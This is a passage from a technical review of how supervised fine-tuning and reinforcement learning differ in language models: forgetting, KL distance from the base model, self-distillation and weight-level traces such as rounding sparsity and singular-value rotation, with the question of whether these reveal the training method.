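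Some of the runs in the original grid may have been too short to be useful. Shenfeld and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 50 updates. If their chemistry set also had about 2,674 examples, one pass with batches of 128 would end after 21 updates, before the rate reached its intended value. Thirty of the 80 SFT settings would end too early in this way. But the other 50 include the gentle settings that worked for Joshi and colleagues, so short runs can't explain the whole disagreement.

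The gap in the robot experiment is harder to attribute to tuning. There, Shenfeld and colleagues used the same settings for RL and SFT, with learning rates from 1 to 30, and SFT still forgot more. All of those runs made a single pass through the data.

The number of updates could explain why a lower learning rate worked for Joshi and colleagues but not for Chen and colleagues, whose Self-SFT runs fell short on the new task at a tenth of the usual rate.

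With AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient. The learning rate times the number of updates therefore roughly limits how far the weights can move. If the batch size and number of passes stay the same, cutting the rate to a tenth also cuts this limit to a tenth. For the 8B model on MMLU, Joshi and colleagues cut the rate from 50 to 10 but also cut the batch size from 128 to 16. This gave eight times as many updates, so the limit rose by 60 per cent.

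The ceiling fell furthest for the 8B model on IFEval, to 40 per cent of its original value, because retuning cut the learning rate to 5 and the batch size only to 32. SFT also lost the most accuracy from retuning here, 4.4 points. These few comparisons can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with the idea that a low learning rate works only with enough updates.

*Forgetting in Language Models* gives more direct evidence, from small models that learned English and then Spanish. At low learning rates, halving the rate doubled the number of updates a model needed to reach a given loss on Spanish. By that rule, Chen and colleagues' model would have needed ten times as many updates, which their extra passes may not have provided. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that a third pass at a low rate improved chemistry performance only slightly and didn't match the best results from higher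 rates.

### Why smaller steps do less damage

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found the same benefit from lower learning rates on medical calculations and on judging whether a product matches a search query. At a rate of 1, their models usually came close to the task accuracy reached at higher rates and kept more of their general abilities. They count rates of 5 and 20 as relatively large, although Joshi and colleagues' gentle settings use 5 to 30. Whether a rate is gentle depends on the model, the data and the number of updates, so a model's learning rate alone wouldn't be enough to predict how much it forgot.

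Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage. If training improves the model's fit to the new data by Δ, using steps of size λ, then under their assumptions

loss of fit on old data ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged, so the limit still allows some forgetting when the steps are tiny, and it allows more when the model learns more. But it is only an upper limit. It doesn't prove that a run with larger steps will forget more.

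Lin and colleagues also prove that, for a given tolerance of forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of tokens per example to which the model assigns low probability. Quadrupling s therefore halves the safe step. This fits their finding that a rate of 5 did about as well as a rate of 1 once they removed the written reasoning from the product examples and left only the labels. The result also suggests why RL might tolerate larger steps, since a model rarely samples low-probability tokens, but the proof covers only SFT.

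Even at a low learning rate of 1, some models still lost general abilities, and some learned noticeably less. On the medical task, giving unlikely tokens less weight in training raised general scores from 69.2 to 71.7 per cent, averaged over three models, but lowered task accuracy from 53.4 to 50.1 per cent.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested whether models fine-tuned at low learning rates forget less only because they learn less. They fine-tuned four 1B models on conversations at several learning rates. At the same training loss, the models trained at higher rates had still forgotten more.

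Their explanation is that doubling the length of a step roughly doubles the shift in the model's internal representations but less than doubles the improvement in the loss. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 1 and shifts the representations by 1, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 1.5 and shifts them by 2. Lowering the loss by 3 then takes either three short steps, which shift the representations by 3 in total, or two long steps, which shift them by 4.

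The effect also depends on the starting model's sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves around its weights. In a sharper model, a step of the same size overshoots more easily. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. For SmolLM3-3B, sharpness and later forgetting both rose abruptly when its developers began lowering the learning rate during pretraining. An SFT recipe that is safe for one starting model may therefore damage another of the same size.

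Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking pretraining to sharpness is partly correlational. They also matched models by how well they fitted the training examples and didn't measure accuracy on new ones, so their results don't show how much a low learning rate reduces accuracy on the task itself.

Sometimes a model lacks the capacity to learn a new task without forgetting, and no learning rate can change that. *Forgetting in Language Models* compares two copies of a 6-million-parameter model, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. During fine-tuning on Spanish, a penalty discouraged both from changing their predictions on text they had generated themselves. The copy pretrained on less data learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had little spare capacity and had to give up some English for each improvement in Spanish. RL might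 face the same limit, but the paper doesn't test this.

The penalty is a form of replay, which means including older material while the model learns something new. When a model had enough capacity, replay allowed fast training at a high learning rate with little forgetting. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and the penalty almost eliminated the model's losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. All three tests are multiple-choice, a format that usually shows less damage than written answers. Still, a model that has forgotten little could have come from SFT, even at a high learning rate.

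### When training stops too early

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always look better with a lower learning rate. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass, which took only 80 updates, the model was much better at maths but worse at following instructions and at conversation. Results outside maths were even worse with a smaller learning rate.

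Over eight passes of training at a rate of 50, scores on many other tasks fell early and later recovered. By the end, the IFEval score had risen from the starting model's 64.2 per cent to 68.9, and the GPQA-Diamond score from 44.1 to 63.3. A smaller rate may look worse after one pass because it leaves the model in the early dip for longer.

This casts some doubt on the 14B comparison by Huan and colleagues, who used the same starting model and the same source of example solutions. Ren and colleagues point out that Huan and colleagues trained for relatively few passes, so some of the damage they found might have disappeared with longer training.

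Ren and colleagues also separated the number of updates from the number of passes over the data. With 640 updates and batches of 32, the model scored 63.4 per cent on IFEval after eight passes over 2,500 examples and 59.8 per cent after one pass over 20,000. It scored 68.9 per cent after eight passes over the 20,000 examples, still with 640 updates but batches of 256. Small batches are therefore not better in themselves. They probably helped Joshi and colleagues because the number of passes was fixed, so smaller batches gave the model more updates.

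The recovery was incomplete in some cases. InternLM2.5-20B-Base finished at 46.9 per cent on IFEval, down from 51.1, and resistance to harmful requests declined even where reasoning improved. Ren and colleagues also started from models without instruction tuning, which had fewer conversational skills to lose, and ran no RL for comparison. Longer training could also do harm, as when performance fell on most tests, including maths, with a constant rate of 100 and 16 passes.

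### Whether tuning also closes the distance

Joshi and colleagues show that tuning SFT can remove most of its extra forgetting, but they don't report KL divergence from the starting model, so they don't show that tuning also removes the extra distance. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with Llama 1B on MMLU, tuning would have to cut the SFT model's distance from the base to about a twelfth to match the GRPO model's.

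Careful tuning might shrink SFT's distance from the base model. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, small networks trained at learning rates from 3 to 1,000 closely followed a single curve of forgetting against KL. If language models did the same, a tuned SFT model that forgot little would also have a low KL.

But Joshi and colleagues also tracked how well their models fitted the new-task examples, and saw no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot badly and those that didn't, so both seem to have learned the example answers about equally closely. If those answers are unlike the starting model's own, learning them closely means moving away from that model at any learning rate. Two models can still fit the examples equally well and differ in KL from the base, so this isn't conclusive either.

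Distance from the base model and forgetting could diverge after tuning, as they did in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. If a tuned SFT model forgets little but stays far from the base, distance could still distinguish it from an RL model. If both measures fall, the SFT model would look like an RL model on both.

### Best results and ordinary results

Careful tuning of supervised fine-tuning removes most of the gap between the lowest forgetting it can achieve and the lowest RL can achieve, at least on the tasks where researchers have tried it. Less than four points remained in the four comparisons with GRPO. Results on the bar exam suggest that a larger gap can survive when the new task is harder to learn without forgetting, but that comparison used SDFT instead of RL, and RL might do better or worse.

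RL and SFT probably differ more in how often ordinary settings cause damage than in how much they forget when carefully tuned. Joshi and colleagues found that SDFT had a wider range of learning rates between mild forgetting, which they set at 2 points, and catastrophic forgetting, at 12. The evidence for RL is less direct. Chen and colleagues' GRPO models lost at most 3.4 points across all their tasks and models, with a recipe that hadn't been tuned to reduce forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues ran RL on language models at rates from 10 to 50, a range in which SFT can do serious damage, and found little forgetting, but their filter could have removed badly damaged runs. A full GRPO sweep that reported every run would show whether RL is less sensitive to its settings.

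Developers can find SFT settings that cause little forgetting without testing many of them. Joshi and colleagues describe a search that starts with the smallest batch size and lowers the learning rate whenever forgetting exceeds two points. In chemistry and tool use, it tested four settings per task instead of 21 and found the best one for each. The search requires testing older abilities during development, but the heavy losses that Tang and colleagues measured in popular SFT models suggest that many developers skip this testing or accept the damage. Severe forgetting is therefore still a plausible sign of SFT, while mild forgetting could come from RL or from SFT tuned to limit it.

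## Supervised training that leaves the same traces as RL

Gentler settings or different training answers can make an SFT model forget less. A small distance from the base model is evidence of RL if the RL algorithm is what keeps RL models close to the base. But if they stay close because of the answers they train on, SFT on similar answers should leave the same traces. The experiments mostly support the second explanation, although their results conflict on whether the model has to write those answers itself.

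### One algorithm with different answers

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this directly in ParityMNIST, the task with handwritten digits. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the starting network's own, which is in effect the network's probabilities with the wrong digits removed. They then ran ordinary SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution.

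Networks trained with SFT on the oracle labels forgot less of the old clothing task than RL networks with the same accuracy on parity. SFT on arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit, caused more forgetting than RL. Both versions of SFT used the same loss, so changing the labels was enough to make SFT cause less forgetting than RL instead of more. The oracle labels probably caused less forgetting than RL because they keep the starting network's ratios between the probabilities of correct digits, while RL tends to favour whichever correct digit was most likely at the start.

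The researchers also ran SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network. The resulting networks matched the RL network on both parity and clothing, within noise, so you couldn't tell from forgetting which network had been trained with RL.

Both tests involve only ten possible outputs. Chen and colleagues worked with language models, collecting the answers that a model wrote during a GRPO run and using them as SFT examples. SFT on these answers improved performance on the new task slightly less than GRPO did and caused slightly more forgetting.

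### Why a model's own answers aren't enough

The SFT examples in these studies range from answers written by another model to answers the current model has just written. The losses in this table are in percentage points, averaged over the two smallest models and three tasks in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Two rows have no numbers because the paper only plots those results.

| Who wrote the answers | When | Loss on other tasks |
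|---|---|---|
| A 70B Llama model (SFT) | Before training | 21.2 |
| The starting model (Self-SFT) | Before training | 17.2 |
| A model in a GRPO run (SFT on RL answers) | During that run | Slightly more than GRPO |
| The current model (Iterative-SFT) | At the start of each pass | Little or no more than GRPO |
| The current model (GRPO) | At every step | 0.6 |

Training on the starting model's own answers instead of another model's reduced forgetting by only four points on average. The oracle labels in ParityMNIST worked much better, although they too came from the starting model's own correct answers.

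The likely reason, as noted earlier, is that Self-SFT uses too few samples. Suppose the starting model always answers a certain prompt correctly, in many different wordings. The filter removes nothing, so the ideal amount of change is zero, and the average SFT gradient on the model's own answers is indeed zero:

Σ π0(y) ∇log π0(y) = Σ ∇π0(y) = ∇1 = 0.

But five sampled answers won't average out exactly, so training raises the probability of those texts relative to everything else the model could have written. GRPO would give all five an advantage of zero.

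Self-SFT also trains mostly on prompts where the model has little left to learn. The researchers kept every correct answer, so a prompt the model gets right 90 per cent of the time contributes 4.5 answers on average, and one it gets right 10 per cent of the time contributes 0.5.

The learning rate may have worsened Self-SFT's forgetting. It was 0.0001 for the small models, well above the low rates in the last section. However, the paper lists one rate per model without separating the methods. If GRPO used the same rate, the rate alone can't explain why only Self-SFT forgot so much.

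Iterative-SFT supports the explanation that too few samples cause the forgetting. Chen and colleagues used it to train two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU until each was about as accurate as the SFT model or better. It forgot far less than Self-SFT, even though it could take more passes. Because the answers are new at each pass, the average gradient on a prompt the model has mastered starts again from zero, so the quirks of one sample don't keep pushing the model in the same direction.

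Iterative-SFT uses a supervised loss but removes wrong answers using the RL reward. If it generated new answers at every step instead of every pass, it would be 1–0 REINFORCE, which counts as RL. A test that sorts models into "SFT" and "RL" would have to draw a line somewhere between these two methods, and forgetting doesn't change sharply at any obvious point.

### On-policy training without a reward

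Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Joshi and colleagues compared with tuned SFT, doesn't check whether answers are correct at all. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, designed it for tasks that have example answers but no reward. The model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only a question x and writes an answer. As the teacher, it sees the question together with an example answer c, and it assigns probabilities to each next token in the student's text. Training then moves the student towards the teacher by reducing

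KL(π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x,c)).

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly. Reversing the KL at each token gave better results in practice, but the student still generated the text.

This gives the student a target near its own behaviour. On a tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct succeeded 42 per cent of the time alone and every time with the example in its context. The teacher's KL(π‖π0) was 0.68, against 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the examples. These figures are probably not totals over whole answers, because 0.68 is below the minimum given by the formula for the closest accurate policy. By that formula, a model that is always right must be at least −ln 0.42, or 0.87, from one that is right 42 per cent of the time. The 0.68 was also measured on the teacher before training, so it doesn't show how far the finished student moved.

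The SDFT paper points out that the method is mathematically a form of RL, with the implicit reward

r(y) = log π(y|x,c) − log π(y|x).

An answer whose log-probability rises from −30 to −20 when the example is added has a reward of 10. This reward comes entirely from the model and the example, so a low distance from the base can't show that anyone scored the model's answers for correctness.

*CRISP* (2026) uses the same approach to shorten a model's reasoning, with a teacher that is the model plus an instruction to be concise. It derives a limit on how far the student moves:

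average change ≤ √(ε/2) + γ.

The change is measured in total variation, which runs from 0 to 1. ε is the remaining KL between student and teacher, and γ is how much the instruction changes the starting model's outputs. If ε is 0.02 and γ is 0.1, the student's change is at most 0.2. *CRISP* presents this bound as an advantage of on-policy self-distillation, but the proof doesn't rely on the student having written the answers, so it would apply equally to an SFT model that had learned to match a nearby teacher.

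An older method from 2024, also called SDFT, does this without sampling during training. *iSDFT* (2026) explains that the model first rewrites the example answers in its own words, then trains on those rewrites with ordinary SFT. This also helps preserve earlier abilities.

Zhu and colleagues provide a comparison that helps separate the target from the text. Their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), keeps the teacher that has seen the example, but the student reads the example answer instead of writing its own. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on tool use, in per cent:

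| | Tool use | Five older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.1 | 62.0 |
| SFT | 62.9 | 57.0 |
| GCD | 71.1 | 57.7 |
| SDFT | 60.8 | 60.4 |

SDFT learned almost as much as SFT but lost only 1.6 points on the older tests, while SFT lost 5.0. GCD lost 4.3, so the self-teacher alone gave little protection. GCD also learned much more than SDFT, which makes the two harder to compare, but the result suggests that writing its own answers helped protect this model.

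On-policy self-distillation isn't reliably safe, however. *iSDFT* cites a 2026 study in which it increased both forgetting and drift from the base. *Denser ≠ Better* gives a reason. Consider a teacher and a KL-minimal policy with the same success rate, and suppose the student copies the teacher exactly. If the starting model succeeds with probability z, the student's extra distance is

z × KL(π0 ‖ teacher, among right answers) + (1 − z) × KL(π0 ‖ teacher, among wrong answers).

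This is zero only if the teacher keeps the starting model's preferences within each group. Models M and N from the first section are both right 90 per cent of the time, but N reverses the starting model's preference between the two right answers. The formula gives 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, which is the difference between their distances of 0.51 and 1.15. A student trained by a teacher like N would move just as far from the starting model, even if the student wrote every training answer.

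### Learning from a separate teacher

In on-policy distillation, the teacher is usually a larger model. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, used this method to isolate the effect of which model writes the answers. They trained an 8B Llama teacher on each of three tasks (medical reasoning, science and Countdown), then trained a 1B Llama student to match its next-token probabilities. The student wrote the answers in some runs, and the teacher wrote them in others. They kept the loss, learning rate and number of updates the same within each comparison and ran each setting with three seeds.

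On-policy training did not consistently reduce forgetting. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points, whether the student or the teacher generated the answers. At the higher rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Across a wider range of learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's answers forgot slightly less than those trained on their own in nearly every comparison. The best average accuracy on the new tasks was 72 per cent with the student's answers and 73 per cent with the teacher's.

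This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that training on newly generated answers prevented most forgetting. The likely explanation is that in RL, the answers sampled from the model are both the text it trains on and the basis of its target, since the reward only changes how often it gives them. In distillation, the student can write the text, but the teacher still sets the target. Both of Piskorz and colleagues' methods pulled the student towards the same teacher, so they were less likely to differ.

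This setup also avoids the problem with Self-SFT. The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position rather than from one sampled token, so it is less likely to memorise a particular text. And because the two models come from the same family, the teacher's answers may not have been very different from what the student would generate.

Piskorz and colleagues didn't report KL from the starting model, so the models could still differ in distance from it even where they forgot the same amount. In some settings, students that wrote their own answers picked up less of the teacher's incidental style, which would tend to keep them closer to the base. But the experiment shows that a model can write all of its own training answers and still forget as much as one trained on answers it didn't write.

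### Which answers cause forgetting

If the distance between the training answers and the model matters, the same examples should affect different models differently. Cheng and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen and Gemma models on a larger Qwen model's maths solutions. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside maths, by 26 points on average, while Qwen got worse on ten and improved on four, for an average loss of 16 points.

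The two models are hard to compare because Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen had not. Gemma therefore started higher on some tests and had further to fall. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, Gemma fell from 52.3 to 1.6 per cent, while Qwen started at 11.8 and also ended at 1.6. Both models also scored zero on HaluEval, which requires yes-or-no answers. Guessing would score higher, so they had probably stopped answering in the required form. Still, training on the same examples raised Qwen's score on difficult science questions from 42.4 to 56.1 per cent, while lowering Gemma's from 38.1 to 32.8.

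*Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical paper, attributes forgetting to new examples that conflict with what the model already does. In its simplified model of reasoning, SFT makes the student follow the teacher's path, which can overwrite an old path, but knowledge that doesn't conflict with the new one survives. Self-distillation avoids this overwriting under the paper's assumptions.

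Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern in individual tokens. They looked at the probability a model gives to the next token in an example, and at the entropy of its prediction, which is low when the model is confident. A "confident conflict" is a token where both are low, meaning that the model confidently predicts a different token. These conflicts were common in SFT examples and rare in text the model had written itself.

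Probability alone can't identify such a conflict. If the example's next token has a probability of 0.001, the SFT loss is 6.9 whether the model gives 0.98 to one rival or spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens. But the entropy is about 0.16 in the first case and 6.9 in the second. The update also differs, because it lowers each rival's logit in proportion to that rival's probability. Training therefore strongly reduces an existing preference for a single rival, but barely changes any one of 999 weak preferences.

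Diao and colleagues ignored the loss on tokens in the bottom 15 per cent for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated forgetting, but it also discarded some of what the model needed to learn. With a related mask, which dropped the 15 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy, the model scored 65.6 on maths, compared with 68.3 before any training.

Their main method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), reduces the weight of low-entropy tokens instead of removing them. The table shows maths accuracy after training, in per cent, and the loss on three general tests, in points:

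| Starting model | Maths, SFT | Maths, EAFT | General loss, SFT | General loss, EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4 | 69.3 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 66.5 | 65.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| GLM4-9B | 40.1 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

The 32B model is the most informative case because it started at 43.8 per cent on maths and so learned a lot with either method. EAFT kept almost all of that gain and removed about two-thirds of the forgetting. It trained on another model's answers, with no reward and no on-policy sampling. The remaining forgetting is small enough that, on its own, it would be weak evidence that the model wasn't trained with RL.

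With suitable examples, SFT can also improve a model at tasks outside the training subject, a strength often credited to RL. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GRPO training on maths raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. The researchers then trained the same starting model by SFT on answers from either the finished RL model or Qwen3-14B. With one correct answer per prompt, both SFT models did worse than the RL model on the other tests, but the one trained on the RL model's answers did better than the one trained on Qwen3-14B's. On MMLU-Pro, the starting model scored 9.2 per cent, and SFT raised this to 19.4 with the RL model's answers but lowered it to 1.1 with Qwen3-14B's.

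The number of answers also mattered. GRPO had trained on eight answers per prompt, so Hou and colleagues expanded the SFT set to match. With about 39,000 correct answers, SFT came close to RL on the other tests. When they added about 98,000 wrong answers to reach GRPO's total, SFT matched RL, perhaps because wrong answers still contain useful steps. SFT on a set of the same size, with 90 per cent of the answers from the RL model and 10 per cent from Qwen3-14B, did better than RL.

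These results measure improvement on other tasks, not KL or forgetting. The starting model's very low score on MMLU-Pro also suggests that some of the gain came from learning to answer in the right format. But the results fit the explanation for Self-SFT's failure, which is that a few answers per prompt, even from a closely related model, are a poor substitute for the many that RL uses.

### What a small distance can reveal

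KL from the base model depends only on the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models assign to answers. If SFT and RL produce models with the same output probabilities, the two models have the same KL from the base and the same expected score on every benchmark, so no test based on outputs can tell them apart. SFT on enough answers from an RL model can approach this case.

A small distance is therefore better evidence about the training answers than about the algorithm. It suggests that the model was trained towards behaviour close to what it already did, and that it didn't memorise a small sample of that behaviour. RL usually meets both conditions, but Iterative-SFT, SDFT and SFT on an RL model's answers can too. Forgetting is a less direct guide to the answers, since Piskorz and colleagues changed it greatly by varying the learning rate while keeping the same teacher.

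A large distance is ambiguous too. It could come from SFT on a very different model's answers, from training the model until it memorises its own answers, or from RL on a task that the starting model could hardly do. RL may also have been used earlier, for example to train the model that wrote the SFT answers. The maths examples that caused heavy forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT runs were correct, but they came from DeepSeek R1, a very different model that was itself trained with RL.

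## Whether weights and internal activity separate the methods better

Models with different weights can produce identical outputs. Someone with both the starting model and the finished one can compare their weights directly, or compare their internal activity as they process the same text. Researchers have found large differences between SFT and RL with both methods of comparison. But some of those differences depend on the number format used to store the weights, and others may reflect how hard the developers trained the model more than whether they used SFT or RL.

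### How many weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL changes only a small part of a model's weights, while SFT changes most of them. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026), a later study of weight changes, gives the share changed by RL as 5 to 30 per cent across seven algorithms. Counting the weights that differ would be a simple test for anyone with both the base and fine-tuned models.

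Shenfeld and colleagues traced the effect to rounding. They had trained their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Near 0.02, the only values it can store are about 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014. Adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02002 gives 0.02003, which rounds back to 0.02002. Near 0.0002, the storable values are more than 100 times closer together, so the same update changes the weight. When the researchers repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed just as well and no longer had unchanged weights.

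In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raising the learning rate also removed most of the sparsity. They argue that rounding can't be the whole cause, because common RL software keeps the optimiser's state and its gradient sums in 32 bits, which lets small updates add up. If so, a weight stays unchanged when its total movement over training is too small to survive rounding, which for the weight of 0.02002 means less than about 0.00006.

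A rounding effect can still be evidence of RL if it appears more often after RL than after SFT. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared 15 fine-tuned models with their starting models and counted a weight as unchanged only if its 16-bit value was identical. These are some of the results:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 2.8% |
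| The resulting 1.5B model | RL, five separate runs | 36.3–53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| The resulting 8B model | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RL, two separate runs | 79.7–79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | 68.3% |

The other three RL models had between 61.7 and 91.7 per cent of their weights unchanged. Any cut-off between 19 and 36 per cent would therefore sort all 15 models correctly, across several sizes and tasks. A cut-off on KL couldn't sort even two small models correctly on three tasks.

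But only three of the 15 are SFT models, all of them trained for reasoning, and a developer's ordinary choices would defeat the test. RL with 32-bit weights or a higher learning rate leaves few weights unchanged. More training also lowers the share of unchanged weights, which was only 38 per cent after an RL run of over 3,000 steps.

The test can also misclassify SFT as RL. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to selected weight matrices and then merges it into the model. If the add-on covers only the attention layers, the other matrices, which hold most of the weights in a typical language model, stay unchanged. A tester relying on the count would then classify the SFT model as RL. Checking which matrices changed could reveal this error, but it wouldn't help with an SFT model whose matrices were all trained in very small steps.

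The positions of the changed weights are also fairly consistent between RL runs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of runs among five RL models that share a starting model. In one block of the network, 55 to 60 per cent of the weights that changed in at least one run of a pair changed in both, against 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. Small weights changed more often than chance would predict, and "principal" weights, which contribute most to a simplified version of each matrix, changed less often.

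They attribute this to the structure of the starting model, which steers RL away from the weights that matter most. When they rotated the weights of two layers without changing the model's outputs, the overlap between the weights changed in different runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. But rounding could produce much of the same pattern, because in every run it hides changes to large weights and shows changes to small ones. Rotating a layer also changes which of its weights are large or small, so rounding could explain the drop in overlap too. The experiment therefore shows that the starting model affects which weights change, but not that RL avoids the important ones.

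### How the weight matrices turn

Measuring the size of every change depends less on rounding than counting the changes does. Most studies that measure size use singular values. A weight matrix converts one list of numbers into another, and a singular value decomposition splits this conversion into separate channels. Each channel maps one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its singular value is its strength. For example, a matrix that triples the horizontal part of an arrow and leaves the vertical part alone has two channels, with singular values of 3 and 1. Training can change the strengths, the directions, or both.

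How far the directions turn depends on the size of the update and on the gap between the singular values. A standard theorem gives the limit as

sin(angle) ≤ size of the update / gap.

In the example the gap is 2, so an update of size 0.1 turns the directions by less than 3 degrees. If the singular values were 3 and 2.9, the same update could swap the two directions. In a trained network, the gaps tend to be wide between the strongest channels and narrow between the weak ones, so a small update mostly turns the weak ones.

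Zhu, Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to explain why RL should preserve a model's main directions. They argue that on-policy training limits how far the model's outputs can move in one step, which limits the size of the weight update. But this argument covers only a single step, and thousands of small steps in the same direction can add up to a large change. The theorem also applies equally to SFT, so an SFT run that changes the weights little enough should preserve the main directions too.

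Their measurements do show a difference. They examined an 8B model that went through SFT and then RL, a long RL run on a 1.5B model, and the two 14B models that Huan and colleagues trained separately from one base. RL barely rotated the strongest directions and barely changed the singular values in all three cases, while SFT changed both more. The 14B pair is the best evidence, because both methods began from the same model and ended at similar maths scores. But it is only one run of each method, and the SFT model had forgotten a great deal, so an SFT run that forgot less might also have rotated its matrices less.

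The same study found small rotations and stable singular values in two models trained with DPO and SimPO. These methods usually train on a fixed set of better and worse answers, with no new sampling as the model changes, though some or all of the answers may have come from the starting model. If the weights of these two models look like those of RL models, the pattern can't be specific to on-policy training.

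Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, found no difference in rotation between SFT and RL. They trained an 11B Llama model and a 7B Qwen model to combine four playing cards into an equation that equals 24, first with SFT and then with PPO, an RL algorithm. The curves of rotation angles for the two stages overlapped, rising from about 25–30 degrees to nearly 90, while the singular values hardly changed.

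These curves are weak evidence that the main directions rotated equally. The calculation sorts the angles from smallest to largest, so the curves would rise in any case. It also includes every singular vector, so the curves don't show whether the leading ones rotated. And if even the smallest angle were 25 degrees, the update would have to be at least 40 per cent as large as the matrix itself, which is far more than fine-tuning normally changes. The paper is also a draft, with editing notes still in the text.

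Another of its experiments suggests that directions can differ even when the angles are equal. When Jin and colleagues replaced the RL-trained Llama model's singular directions with those of the SFT model, its accuracy on a variant of the card game with new rules fell from 16.2 to 10.6 per cent. The same swap made little difference for Qwen (19.8 to 19.0 per cent).

The broadest comparison is *GRRR*, which covers 12 chains of public models from eight families, ranging from 1.5B to 14B parameters. Qi and colleagues wrote each weight update in the coordinates of the pretrained matrix and split it into three parts: changes in the strength of existing channels, new mixtures of existing channels, and changes outside those channels. They measured the cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after each training stage. This similarity is 1 when the two lists have the same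 proportions, and it exceeded 0.9999 for every stage, both SFT and RL.

This result and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' finding that SFT distorts the singular values may both be correct, because the two studies measure change differently. Cosine similarity ignores uniform scaling, so doubling every singular value would leave it at exactly 1. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues divide the size of the change by the size of the original values, so the same doubling would count as a change of 100 per cent. Even without any scaling, a cosine of 0.9999 allows a change of 1.4 per cent by their measure. Qi and colleagues did find that larger updates tend to scale all the singular values by a similar amount.

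The studies also differ in what they compared:

| Comparison | Starting point of RL | Matched on the new task? | SFT and RL differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 14B | Same base as SFT | Roughly, on maths | Yes, SFT turned more |
| Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 8B | The SFT model | No | Yes, SFT turned more |
| Jin and colleagues | The SFT model | No | No, the angles overlap |
| Qi and colleagues | Varies by chain | No | No clear difference in kind |

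Qi and colleagues observed that SFT updates are often larger than RL updates, but the part of the update that changes channel strengths didn't cleanly separate the two methods. Removing that part left the model within 4.3 points of its full score in 24 of the 25 training stages that improved maths scores. The exception was the 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which is also one of the three SFT models in the table of unchanged weights. Without that part, it lost 20.3 points and often fell into long loops of second-guessing without giving an answer. Both methods therefore seem to improve models mainly by remixing existing channels and adding to them, and to differ more in the size of the change than in the kind of change.

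The directions of the updates might still help distinguish the methods. In the chains where RL followed SFT, the RL rotations were nearly perpendicular to the SFT ones. But unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this shows only that RL was not simply continuing or undoing SFT. A tester with only the first and last models also couldn't separate RL's contribution from SFT's.

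Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that the singular values of the weight change after RL began with one large value, dropped quickly, and then declined slowly. They attribute the large value to the form of the gradient, which is an average of rank-one matrices, one for each token. But SFT gradients have the same form, with a weight of 1 in place of the advantage, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a different pattern after SFT.

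Another result from Ye and colleagues may be more useful. They kept only the strongest channel of each model's update, scaled it up to the size of the full update, and retested the model. Models trained only with RL mostly got worse at general tasks. A Llama model whose training had also included two rounds of SFT got better on three of four tests, and its score on a safety test rose from 45.2 to 66.1 per cent. Ye and colleagues suggest that the procedure removed some of the damage from SFT. If this held for more models, a model's response to the procedure could be a sign of how it was trained, but one model trained with both methods is very little evidence.

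### Activity inside the model

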